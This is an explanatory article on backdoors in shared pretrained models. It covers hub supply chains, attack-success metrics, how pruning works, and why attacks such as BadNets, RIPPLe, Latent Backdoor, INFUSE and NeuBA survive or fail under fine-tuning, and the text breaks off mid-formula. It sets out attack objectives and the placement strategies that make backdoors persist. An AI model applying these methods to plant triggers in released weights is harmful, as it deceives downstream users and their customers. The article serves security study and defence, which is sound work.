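# Backdoors in downloaded pretrained models: how they pass to fine-tuned models and whether pruning removes them

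## Downloaded weights, fine-tuning, backdoors and pruning

A pretrained model is a neural network that somebody has already trained on broad data and released for others to adapt. The download is mostly a file of weights, the numbers set by training. A small image classifier has millions of them, and a large language model has many billions. The user then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job, such as sorting chest X-rays or routing customers' letters. Fine-tuning saves most of the cost of building a model from scratch, but the user relies on weights that a stranger produced, and nobody can tell everything the model will do by inspecting them.

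A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. The condition is usually the presence of a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or a rare word in a sentence. The model performs as expected on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Users commonly fine-tune or prune the weights they download. Pruning sets part of the network to zero so that it takes less computation to run. Either change might destroy a backdoor, and researchers have proposed both as ways to remove backdoors.

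### From publisher to user

Developers share model weights on hubs, public sites where anyone can post or download models. Hugging Face runs the largest hub, where Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2,942,466 public models for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. A model on a hub can pass through several developers. For example, a company might train a language model and upload its weights. A second developer might fine-tune that model and upload the result, a third might shrink the fine-tuned version to fit on a laptop, and a fourth might build on the third's file without having looked at the original.

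Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 derivatives of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 over five generations. Eighteen were derived directly from IBM's release, and only two of those, both fine-tunes, had descendants. The remaining 128 models therefore all descend from those two. A backdoor in either one could spread through much of the family even if IBM's own file were clean.

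Uploaders declare a parent for about three in ten models on the hub. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, retrieved the metadata of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and found a recorded parent for 750,495, or 29.4%. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%, carry the tag in which an uploader names the base model. Both figures count only declared parents, so the true share of models with a parent is probably higher.

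In the network that Wei and colleagues built from these links, 43.7% of the models belong to one connected group, which includes widely used older models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. Among newer families, Alibaba's Qwen has the most derivatives. According to Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen has 151,448 and Google's models have 82,506. Alibaba, evidently counting by different rules, claims more than 300,000, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

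An attacker can tamper with a downloaded model at several points, most directly by being its publisher. In *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026), the attacker releases what looks like a general-purpose image model and has no access to the user's data or training afterwards. The attacker must still guess the kind of task well enough to collect a small stand-in dataset. For example, someone who wants to corrupt pneumonia detectors could gather chest X-rays from a public source. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) also assumes, for language models, that the attacker can change the weights in any way before release but has no control afterwards.

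An attacker with no reputation can exploit a well-known model's reputation by altering the model and posting the copy as a convenient repackaging. Such copies don't stand out because honest intermediaries also repackage many models. The third-largest source of derivatives in the Hugging Face report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune builds. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of model downloads are of systems that have gone through two or more rounds of derivation. Derivatives also come with less documentation, according to Laufer and colleagues, who found that a derivative's model card, the page that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's.

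In the remaining route, an attacker plants poisoned examples where an honest publisher will collect training data, and the publisher unknowingly trains on them and releases a backdoored model. Egashira and colleagues cite demonstrations of such poisoning in pretraining, in instruction tuning and in the reinforcement learning that shapes a chat model's behavior. A publisher's good reputation doesn't protect users from this attack, and users can seldom check the training data themselves. Only 7.1% of the models in the *Permissive-Washing* collection declare their training datasets.

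A checksum, a short code that verifies that a download arrived intact, is little help against a backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a checksum supplied with a malicious model does not establish that the model behaves well. The checksum can reveal that someone altered a copy after the publisher computed the code, but if the attacker computed the code, the malicious model will match it.

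### Malicious weights and malicious code

A model file can also do harm regardless of what the network computes. Python's pickle format, a common way to save models, can carry instructions that the computer executes while loading the file. An attacker who hides code there may control the machine before the model processes any input. Such files have appeared on model hubs. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites the nullifAI incident on Hugging Face, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites malicious pickle files that the security firm JFrog found.

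The standard remedies are scanners for pickle files and a replacement format, safetensors, that stores the weights without executable code. These protect against malicious code that runs when the file is loaded. A safetensors file can still contain a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of numbers like the rest of the weights. A backdoor can also be hidden in the chat template, a small program, bundled with a language model, that formats the conversation before the model processes it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) demonstrates trigger-dependent behaviour in eighteen models by editing only the template. Fine-tuning or pruning the weights would not remove that edit.

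The hub incidents above involve code, so they are not evidence of harmful backdoors in the weights themselves outside research and demonstrations. Researchers usually test attacks and defences on weight backdoors they planted themselves. For example, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announces a scanner for such backdoors but names no case from a hub. Its tests covered clean models and models into which the researchers had injected backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and its example of the danger is a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic.

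That is weak evidence that no such case exists, because a good backdoor has little noticeable effect in normal use and the tools for finding one are new. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors* classified 22 models during its development. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Researchers have shown many times that weight backdoors work, but the number in circulation is unknown.

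### Three ways to fine-tune

Many models consist of an encoder, which turns an input into a vector of features, and an output layer, which turns the features into an answer. A user with a new task usually replaces the output layer with a new one. The user then chooses which weights to allow to change, and this choice matters a good deal.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in both the encoder and the output layer. In output-layer-only fine-tuning, the user freezes the encoder and trains only a new last layer. Whatever the attacker wrote into the encoder therefore remains unchanged, and the user's data affect only how the output layer maps the encoder's features to answers.

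Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies somewhere between. Let W be one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. The user freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number such as 8. The model computes with

W + BA

in place of W, usually with a constant factor on the product. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, the user trains 65,536 numbers where full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. The user can publish A and B alone, as a small adapter file for others to load on top of the same base model, or add BA into W and publish what looks like any other set of weights. Unlike output-layer-only training, LoRA reaches into the encoder. But it can only push each matrix in a few directions.

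Adapters are common. Wei and colleagues count 270,177 adapter models and 243,502 fine-tunes in their network (a model can fall under more than one type). An experiment showing that full fine-tuning destroys a backdoor is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about what happens when users train adapters, as many on the hub do. Nor can we infer that a backdoor survives just from how many weights stayed frozen, for reasons to do with how fine-tuned models inherit backdoors. Sparse fine-tuning is a different method, in which the user trains only a chosen subset of the existing weights, or trains a pruned model while keeping its removed weights at zero.

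### Measuring a backdoor

The usual recipe for planting a backdoor appears in a survey by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*. The attacker picks a trigger τ that is rare in ordinary data, stamps it on some of the training examples, changes the labels of those examples to a target y*, and trains on the stamped and the clean examples together. The backdoored weights are those that minimise

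Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(x ⊕ τ), y*) over the stamped ones,

where f is the model, L measures its error and x ⊕ τ is the input x with the trigger on it. The first sum keeps the model good at its job. The second ties the trigger to the target. An attacker who can only poison data controls the examples, while a malicious publisher can also rewrite the loss or edit weights directly.

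Two measurements correspond to the two sums. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. To measure ASR for a backdoor with a trigger, the tester adds the trigger to every test input and counts how many the model assigns to the target class.

The plain ASR is flawed because some test inputs already belong to the target class, and the model will assign them to it whether or not the trigger has any effect. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a stricter flip rate. It excludes every input whose true class is the target, then counts the remaining inputs that the model puts in another class without the trigger and in the target class with it. Cheng and colleagues describe an intermediate measure, the label flip rate, which also excludes inputs that truly belong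 to the target class but doesn't check how the model classified the others without the trigger.

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 tissue images, 600 without a tumour and 400 with one, and the attacker's target label is "no tumour". Without a trigger, the classifier labels 570 of the 600 healthy images correctly and mislabels 20 of the 400 tumour images as "no tumour". The tester then stamps a patch on all 1,000 images. The table gives the results for a patch that has no effect, one that changes 40 of the correctly labelled tumour images to "no tumour", and one that changes 360 of them. None of these patches changes the classifier's label for any healthy image.

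| Effect of the patch | Labelled "no tumour" | Plain ASR | Label flip rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 590 of 1,000 | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Turns 40 tumours | 630 of 1,000 | 63% | 15% | 10% |
| Turns 360 tumours | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

A model with no backdoor has a plain ASR of 59%. Worse, the plain ASR is nearly the same in the first row and the second, where the patch hides one tumour in ten.

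This happens in published results too. Jin and colleagues tested an earlier attack, Latent Backdoor, on Camelyon17, a two-class collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The user in their set-up fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on data from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth. The attack's ASR was 57.02%, but its flip rate was only 1.89%, so the backdoor barely worked. Their own attack had an ASR of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81%, so that backdoor did work, though the ASR overstated how well. On UC Merced, a set of aerial images with more classes, the same attack's figures were closer, at 94.11% and 87.46%. When a test has more classes, a smaller share of its images usually belongs to the target class already, so the choice of measure matters less.

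ASR also means different things in different papers. For NeuBA, an attack with no target class, it is the share of triggered images that the model misclassifies. For models that write text, there may be no classes at all. Egashira and colleagues, who study backdoors that need no trigger in the prompt, have another language model rate the harmfulness of each answer to a harmful request on a five-point scale, and count a four or a five as a success. It is risky to compare percentages across such definitions, and a defence that "reduces ASR to 50%" may have worked completely or hardly at all, depending on the test set.

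### What pruning removes

Neuron pruning removes whole neurons, channels of an image network, or attention heads of a language model. This makes the matrices smaller, which helps on any computer. Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero without changing the network's shape. The share of weights that are zero is called sparsity. According to Egashira and colleagues, removing whole blocks can suit the hardware better but typically reduces accuracy more or requires extensive retraining, while weight pruning can reach high sparsity with little loss of accuracy and generally no retraining. Weight pruning is therefore the easier choice for a user who wants a downloaded language model to fit in memory. The pruning methods that Egashira and colleagues examine work with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

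These pruning methods all give each weight a score and zero the weights with the lowest scores. Magnitude pruning uses the weight's absolute value, |w|, as the score and compares all the weights in a layer. It takes little compute but is crude at high sparsity. Egashira and colleagues left 50% magnitude pruning out of their main tests because it ruined even unattacked models. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fell to 0% on several benchmarks.

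Wanda, a later method, takes into account how strong a signal each weight receives. The user runs a small calibration dataset through the model, records the values that arrive at each input feature, and computes their norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is

|w| · ‖x‖.

Suppose two weights feed the same output neuron. One is 0.1 and its input has norm 10, and the other is 0.5 and its input has norm 1. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by its input norm, which gives scores of 1.0 and 0.5, so if it has to remove one, it removes the larger weight. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight instead, although that weight contributes more to the neuron's output on the calibration data. Wanda compares weights separately for each output neuron, which keeps one neuron from losing nearly all its inputs because another neuron's weights have higher scores.

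SparseGPT starts from a score similar to Wanda's. If the input features are uncorrelated, the score is roughly the square of Wanda's, so it ranks the two weights in the example in the same order. SparseGPT works through the matrix in blocks, typically of 128 columns. After zeroing some weights in a block, it adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's outputs on the calibration data close to what they were. For example, suppose a neuron computes 0.3a + 0.5b, and the inputs a and b are always equal in the calibration data. Deleting the first weight alone would cut the output from 0.8b to 0.5b, so SparseGPT raises the remaining weight to 0.8, which keeps the output the same. Pruning by magnitude or with Wanda leaves the publisher's values in every surviving weight, whereas SparseGPT also changes surviving weights.

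Users can combine these scores with a fixed pattern such as 2:4 sparsity, which sets two of every four consecutive weights to zero. This removes as many weights as ordinary 50% sparsity, and some hardware runs the regular pattern faster. But it can reduce accuracy more, because two weights in each group of four must be removed even when all four are important.

Wanda and SparseGPT score weights using calibration data, which is ordinary text. Egashira and colleagues used 512 samples from WikiText, one of the default options in vLLM. An attacker's trigger will hardly ever occur in such a sample, so the score measures how much a weight matters to clean inputs, not what it does when the trigger is present. Pruning removes a weight that serves the backdoor if its inputs are weak on clean text and keeps it if they are strong. The attacker can compute nearly the same scores before releasing the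 model, and some attacks use them to decide where to put the malicious behaviour.

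## How a backdoor survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how the error on the user's examples would change if that weight changed slightly. A weight that has no effect on those examples has a gradient of zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change it. The user's examples almost never contain the attacker's trigger, so weights that matter only when the trigger is present can stay nearly unchanged. Experiments have produced quite different results on how often real backdoors are stored in such weights.

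### Weights that clean data leave alone

The argument is simplest for a ReLU neuron, a standard unit in image networks. The neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z = w · x + b, and outputs a = z if z is positive and a = 0 otherwise. For one training example with loss L, the gradient for the incoming weights is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · 1[z > 0] · x,

where 1[z > 0] is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it isn't. Suppose an attacker arranges for z to be positive when there is a yellow square in the corner of the image and negative on every image without one. On clean data the middle factor is always 0, so the incoming weights don't move. The outgoing weights don't move either, because their gradient is proportional to a, which is also 0.

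That leaves weight decay, a common adjustment that shrinks every weight a little at each step whatever its gradient. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η and decay λ, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, the multiplier is 0.999995, and after 10,000 steps the remaining share of the weight is

0.999995^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.951.

So about 95% of the weight remains. The trigger's signal passes through both the incoming and the outgoing weights, so its effect on the next layer falls to about 90% of its original size if the bias b shrinks with them. Halving a single weight would take about 139,000 steps.

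These figures depend on the optimiser. Momentum of 0.9, a common setting for image networks, multiplies the long-run effect of each step by about ten, so 10,000 steps leave 61% of the weight. Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, can shrink the weight much faster. If the user adds the weight decay to the gradient, the decay is the dormant neuron's entire gradient, and Adam scales it up until the weight moves toward zero by roughly the full learning rate at every step. AdamW, the usual variant for language models, applies the decay separately, so the weight shrinks slowly.

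Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give a more general form of the argument for a linear classifier. For an example x with label y, the gradient is

(σ(w · x) − y) · x,

where σ(w · x) is the model's predicted probability. Every update is thus a multiple of some training example, and the total change in w is a sum of such multiples. In any direction at right angles to all the user's examples, w stays exactly as the attacker left it. Such directions must exist if the user has fewer examples than the input has dimensions. For instance, take images of three pixels whose third pixel is always 0 in the user's data. If the attacker has put a weight of 6 on that pixel, the weight is still 6 after fine-tuning, and lighting up the pixel still adds 6 to the score.

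The gradient for any layer of a deep network has the same form, with the previous layer's outputs in place of x. A layer therefore keeps its response to any input pattern that clean data never produce, even in part. The activation of the dormant neuron is one such pattern for the next layer.

### Where the argument breaks down

In practice, a network trained on poisoned data may spread the backdoor over neurons that also process ordinary inputs. Those neurons receive gradients during fine-tuning, and the updates could weaken or strengthen the backdoor, depending on whether training on the user's task moves the shared weights away from or toward values that make the trigger work.

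Many networks use activation functions other than ReLU. BERT, for example, uses GELU, a smooth curve that resembles ReLU but still has a small slope at moderately negative inputs, about −0.08 at z = −1 and −0.01 at z = −3. A neuron that is nearly inactive on clean data therefore still receives a small gradient from each example.

A neuron can also lose its function when earlier layers change, even if its own weights don't. Suppose a neuron fires when a yellow-square feature exceeds 5. The feature is 8 when the trigger is present and at most 3 otherwise. If fine-tuning rescales an earlier layer so that the trigger produces only 4, the neuron no longer fires and the backdoor stops working. If clean images begin to produce 6, the neuron fires on them and starts to receive gradients.

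The attacker's last difficulty is that users with a new task normally replace the output layer. If the dormant neuron feeds the new layer directly, its outgoing weights start at random values and stay random, because clean data give them no gradient. The trigger still disturbs the model but pushes it toward a class the attacker didn't choose. To get a particular label, the attacker needs the trigger to produce features that the model will learn to associate with that label from the user's own data.

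### The early attacks

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used traffic signs to test whether a fine-tuned model inherits a backdoor. They trained a detector on US signs so that it mislabelled those bearing a sticker the size of a Post-it note. Three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer fired only when the sticker was present, much like the idealised neuron above. Then, acting as the user, they left the convolutional layers unchanged and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs.

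The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish images but only 61.6% of images with the sticker. For a network built the same way from a clean US detector, accuracy dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The trigger neurons still fired in the Swedish network, but their effect was much weaker than in the US detector, where the sticker cut accuracy to 1.3%. This fits the point about replaced layers, since the new layers started from random weights and were trained without those neurons firing.

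Gu and colleagues strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the incoming weights of the trigger neurons before release. With a factor of 20, accuracy on stickered signs fell to 45.1%, 25 points below the clean-origin network. This gap seems to be the source of the often-quoted 25% drop. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. The attacker's convolutional layers stayed frozen in all these runs, so we can't tell from them what full fine-tuning would have done.

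Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, designed Latent Backdoor so that a backdoor targeting a chosen label would still work after the output layer was replaced. Suppose an attacker wants a company's future face-recognition system to mistake anyone wearing a certain sticker for one particular employee. The attacker takes a public face model, temporarily adds the employee as a class, and computes a sticker pattern that makes other faces produce the employee's features at a chosen inner layer. The attacker then trains the model further to make the features match more closely, deletes the employee from the output layer, and publishes the model. When the company adds the employee's photographs and trains a new output layer, that layer links those features to the employee's name, completing the backdoor.

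On a 16-layer face model, the attack had an ASR of 100% when the user froze the first 14 or 15 layers. The ASR still averaged 92.4% with a single photograph of the target. But when the researchers planted the trigger at layer 14 and the user also trained any earlier layer, the ASR fell to 0%. (Jin and colleagues cite this as a fall from 99% to 0% when the user tunes every layer.) The ASR probably fell because the match between sticker and face depends on a particular set of early layers, and nothing in clean training preserves the match when those layers change.

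Yao and colleagues thought it plausible that users would freeze these layers. A publisher can recommend which layers to freeze, and Google's and Facebook's tutorials at the time suggested training only the last layer.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, gave the user much more freedom. They fine-tuned every weight of BERT, for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002. To predict what that would do to a backdoor, they compared two gradients. Let L_P be the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label, and L_FT the user's loss on clean ones. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the attacker's loss by approximately

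−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT.

If the gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, and the fine-tuning step raises the attacker's loss and weakens the backdoor. If the product is zero, as it is for the dormant neuron, the step has no first-order effect on the backdoor. If it is positive, clean fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor.

The attack, RIPPLe, therefore minimises

L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT),

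where λ here sets the strength of a penalty on weights at which the gradients conflict. The attacker rarely has the user's data, so a public dataset for a similar task stands in for it when computing ∇L_FT.

Kurita and colleagues added a second technique, called embedding surgery. A language model stores a vector for each word or word piece, and training on clean text barely changes the vectors of those that rarely appear in it. They chose rare strings such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers and replaced their vectors with the average vector of ten words associated with the target class. If the target is positive sentiment, these might be words like "great" and "amazing". The rest of the network then treats "cf" much like strong praise, and fine-tuning on the user's data is unlikely to change that.

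Both techniques worked, but plain poisoning often did too. The user's task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker prepared the model for the same kind of task, with "positive" as the target label. A clean model had a label flip rate of 4.2%. Plain poisoning on the user's own dataset, Yelp reviews or Amazon reviews gave a rate of 100%, even after gentle fine-tuning of every weight. It failed only with IMDb reviews, where its flip rate was 14.5%, compared with 99.8% for RIPPLe and 100% for the version with embedding surgery. RIPPLe improved clean accuracy more consistently than it raised the flip rate.

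Fine-tuning tends to change a language model's upper layers more than its lower ones, so it may overwrite a backdoor in the upper layers. Layerwise weight poisoning, an attack that Linyang Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains the trigger's effect into the output of each layer so that the lower layers carry the backdoor too.

### Fine-tuning as a defence

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) came to nearly the opposite conclusion for image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They trained the whole model on clean data in three scenarios. In the encoder-based scenario, the user adapts a pretrained encoder to a new task. In the transfer-based scenario, the user replaces the output layer of a complete classifier. In the standalone scenario, the classifier is ready to deploy, and the user fine-tunes it only to remove a possible backdoor.

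Ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors best from encoders. BadEncoder, an attack that ties the trigger to a fixed feature vector, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8% on STL10, an image dataset with ten equally common classes. One epoch of fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 12.7%, close to the roughly 10% expected of a clean model. STL10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so an epoch takes few steps and weight decay can change the weights very little. Gradients from the clean data must therefore have changed the weights BadEncoder relied on, or the layers feeding them.

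Fine-tuning removed backdoors less reliably in the other scenarios. A BadNets backdoor in a complete classifier for CIFAR10, another ten-class set, still had an ASR of 22.1% after 100 epochs, down from 94.5%. In the standalone scenario, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes failed altogether, even on the clean version of the model's own training data. A plausible reason is that such a model already fits the data well, so the gradients are small nearly everywhere and do little to disturb the backdoor.

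Sha and colleagues found that a large learning rate stops the model from responding to the trigger, while a small one preserves clean accuracy. Their "super-fine-tuning" uses both by raising the learning rate linearly from a low base to a high peak, dropping it back to the base, and repeating. After a set number of epochs, ten in their experiments, the peaks become lower. On the BadNets classifier, this cut the ASR to 9.6% within three epochs, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. In the standalone scenario, it cut the ASR of Blended, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, from 99.7% to 8.2%.

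The title of Sha and colleagues' paper overstates what users can count on. Even what they call conventional fine-tuning used the same learning rate as the original training. Many users choose a much lower rate to keep what the pretrained model has learned, as Kurita and colleagues did with BERT. The two sets of results may well be compatible, but the studies also differ in model type, data and attack, so the learning rate is not the only possible explanation for the different results.

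One result also hints that fine-tuning did not return the models to a clean state. An attacker who regained access to one fine-tuned classifier could retrain the same backdoor into it in two epochs, compared with seven for a model that had never been backdoored.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared how different backdoors survive the same fine-tuning. In their setup, an attacker publishes a classifier for German traffic signs, and a user fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. A backdoor trained in with poisoned data, as in BadNets, faded slowly during fine-tuning, while a "handcrafted" backdoor, made by editing the network's weights directly, disappeared after one epoch. The curves show one example of each attack, so the exact speeds mean little. But because the user's data and training were the same, the difference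 suggests that the way an attacker writes a backdoor into the weights affects how long it lasts.

A third backdoor in the same test, built into the model's architecture instead of its trained weights, did not fade. The attacker added a connection from the input image to a late layer, with a fixed calculation that detects a small checkerboard. This backdoor survived even when the user discarded all the weights and trained the architecture from scratch on another dataset, which removed both weight backdoors. It reaches users through a model's code or definition, so a user who loads only the weights into a trusted implementation would avoid it.

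### Choosing the parts that barely change

Kurita and colleagues tried to predict the direction of the user's updates. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead measured which parts of a model change least during fine-tuning and put the backdoor there. Their attack, INFUSE, targets vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

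The attacker first fine-tunes a clean copy of the model on several tasks and compares each module before and after. Each module's score combines the average absolute change in its weights, a second average that counts changes more heavily if they strongly affect the loss, and how much the module's outputs differ on the same inputs. In these models, the vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head, which turns features into movements, and than the small module that reads the robot's own position. The attacker freezes the parts that change a lot and trains only the stable ones on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations, with an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger.

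After clean fine-tuning on four groups of tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated household jobs, INFUSE had an average ASR of 95.3% on the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA model. BadVLA, an earlier attack designed for such models, had 31.7%, and a BadNets-style attack 7.8%. ASR here measures how far the trigger stops the robot from doing its job, with a deduction if the attacked model is also worse without the trigger. On one group of tasks, the attacked model succeeded 2.0% of the time with the mug in view and 95.6% without it, where a normal model managed 96.2% and 96.9%. The ASR is then

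(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) ≈ 96.6%.

Any failure counts, so a high ASR doesn't establish that the robot carried out the particular movement the attacker wanted.

The comparison with BadVLA involves several differences at once. A better test of the idea is an ablation in which Zhou and colleagues varied only where they planted the backdoor:

| Where the attacker trained the backdoor | Average ASR after clean fine-tuning |
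|---|---|
| Modules that fine-tuning changes a lot | 10.8% |
| Whole model | 42.2% |
| Modules that fine-tuning barely changes | 95.3% |

This is strong evidence that a backdoor's location affects whether it survives fine-tuning, at least for these tasks. Unlike the idealised dormant neuron, the vision and language parts are in constant use on clean inputs, so they receive gradients. But the user's training changes them little, perhaps because the action head can learn most of what is new in the task.

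Zhou and colleagues' experiments do not fully support their claim that the attack withstands arbitrary fine-tuning. They planted the OpenVLA backdoor using LIBERO-90, and the user then fine-tuned the model on four groups of tasks from the same benchmark. The attack also worked when the fine-tuning data was less similar, with an ASR of 91.7% for another model, SpatialVLA, after fine-tuning on a different robot dataset. On a physical robot arm the ASR was 79.8%, but even the normal model completed only 29.3% of its tasks there, so the trigger had few successes to disrupt. The assumption that the vision and language parts barely change might also not hold if a user retrained them at a high learning rate.

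### Biases that nobody planted

Fine-tuned models can also inherit faults that no attacker intended through the same mechanism. Salman and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which dogs, but never cats, appeared with people, then fine-tuned it to tell dogs from cats in photographs without people. Because the new photographs contained no people, they gave the model no training signal to unlearn the association between people and dogs. The fine-tuned model was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether fine-tuning updated only the output layer or the whole network.

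They also found biases in a model they had not tampered with. A network trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, associates round yellow shapes with tennis balls and chain-like patterns with fences. After fine-tuning on CIFAR10, which contains neither class, the network still changed its answers when the researchers laid those shapes over the test images. A model trained on CIFAR10 from scratch did not change its answers this way.

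In a controlled experiment, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures without changing the labels, trained a model on the altered data, and fine-tuned it on other datasets without the square. The square still caused errors on every dataset when the encoder was frozen. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Adding the square to more of the source images made the original model more sensitive to it but did not clearly affect the fine-tuned model. This suggests that a high attack success rate before release may be a poor predictor of whether a deliberate backdoor survives fine-tuning.

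Another test helps separate the role of the data from that of the frozen layers. The researchers added the square to the user's training images at random, so that it no longer predicted any class. Some of the bias remained with a frozen encoder, but full fine-tuning removed it, because the square now appeared in the clean data and the gradient could change the weights that responded to it. Someone who suspects a particular bias can use this remedy, but it is much less useful against a backdoor, because the user would have to know the trigger.

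### Conditions that favour survival

Freezing layers has the clearest effect on whether a backdoor survives. It decided the outcome for Latent Backdoor, and it increased the transfer of bias in every setting that Salman and colleagues compared directly. In a harsher test of older attacks, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned all of a ResNet-50 on RESISC, a set of aerial images in 45 classes. The ASR of one attack, FAB, fell from 97.3% to 22.4%. NeuBA counts any misclassification as a success, and its ASR fell from 97.8% to 7.5%, which is about the error rate of a good model on this task without a trigger. But full fine-tuning doesn't always remove a backdoor, as the BERT results show, and some attacks rely on it to activate a backdoor that is dormant in the released model.

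A backdoor also survives better when the user's task closely matches the attacker's, and sharing the same labels is not enough. Jin and colleagues prepared their own attack, Poison-then-Hide, on photographs of house numbers. When the user fine-tuned and tested on similar photographs, the flip rate was 45.22%. When the user used handwritten digits instead, it was 0.04%, although the ten labels were the same and the model read 99.39% of the digits correctly. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole drop. When the researchers changed only the test images to handwritten digits, the flip rate fell to 1.07%, so the trigger largely failed on such images even without fine-tuning on them.

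A backdoor should be more likely to survive fine-tuning with a low learning rate and few steps, because the weights stay closer to where the attacker put them. Sha and colleagues' experiments support this for the learning rate, and the slow fading of the BadNets backdoor on Belgian signs supports it for the number of steps. But even brief fine-tuning can destroy a fragile backdoor, particularly at a high learning rate. One epoch removed the handcrafted backdoor and most of BadEncoder.

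These conditions are common because they also make a pretrained model worth downloading. People look for a model whose original task resembles their own, and if they have little data, they change its weights only slightly or freeze most of them. Tuning more layers on so little data can reduce accuracy. When Yao and colleagues unfroze more of the face model without enlarging the training set, its clean accuracy fell.

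## Backdoors planted without knowing the downstream task

Latent Backdoor survives the replacement of the output layer only because the attacker knows in advance which person the user will add. The publisher of a general-purpose model can't count on knowing the task, because one user may use the model to filter spam and another to sort news. A backdoor planted without knowing the task is called task-agnostic. It has to work through the encoder's features, whatever output layer the user adds.

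### Tying the trigger to a fixed vector

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, proposed NeuBA, an attack that makes the encoder produce the same features for every input that contains the trigger. Let f(x) be the feature vector for input x. The attacker picks a vector v for the trigger τ and trains the model to minimise

L_PT + L_BD,

where L_PT is the ordinary pretraining loss on clean data and L_BD penalises any difference between f(x ⊕ τ) and v. The first term keeps the model useful. The second makes f(x ⊕ τ) close to v whatever x is.

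The user then adds an output layer with weights W and biases b, which computes one score per label, Wf(x) + b, and picks the label with the highest score. For a triggered input the scores are approximately

Wv + b,

which doesn't depend on x. Nearly all triggered inputs therefore get the same label, the one with the largest entry in Wv + b. The attacker doesn't choose this label or need to know that it exists.

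Suppose a company sorts letters into complaints, orders and queries, using an encoder with only two features, f₁ and f₂. After fine-tuning, its output layer computes

complaint = 2f₁ − f₂ + 0.5
order = −f₁ + 2f₂
query = −f₁ − f₂.

The table gives the scores for four triggers, each of which the attacker tied to a different vector.

| Vector v | Complaint | Order | Query | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
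| (3, −3) | 9.5 | −9 | 0 | Complaint |
| (−3, 3) | −8.5 | 9 | 0 | Order |
| (−3, −3) | −2.5 | −3 | 6 | Query |
| (3, 3) | 3.5 | 3 | −6 | Complaint |

With the first trigger alone, the attacker could make the model label any letter a complaint but could not produce the other two labels. With the first three triggers, the attacker could produce every label.

Fine-tuning the encoder will probably move the triggered features away from v, but the label can stay the same. If the first trigger's features drift from (3, −3) to (1.5, −1), the scores become 4.5, −3.5 and −0.5, and the letter is still labeled a complaint. The fourth trigger is more fragile, because a drift from (3, 3) to (2.8, 3) changes its label to "order".

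It helps to choose vectors that are far apart. In a two-class task, the label depends on the sign of

(w₁ − w₂) · v + (b₁ − b₂),

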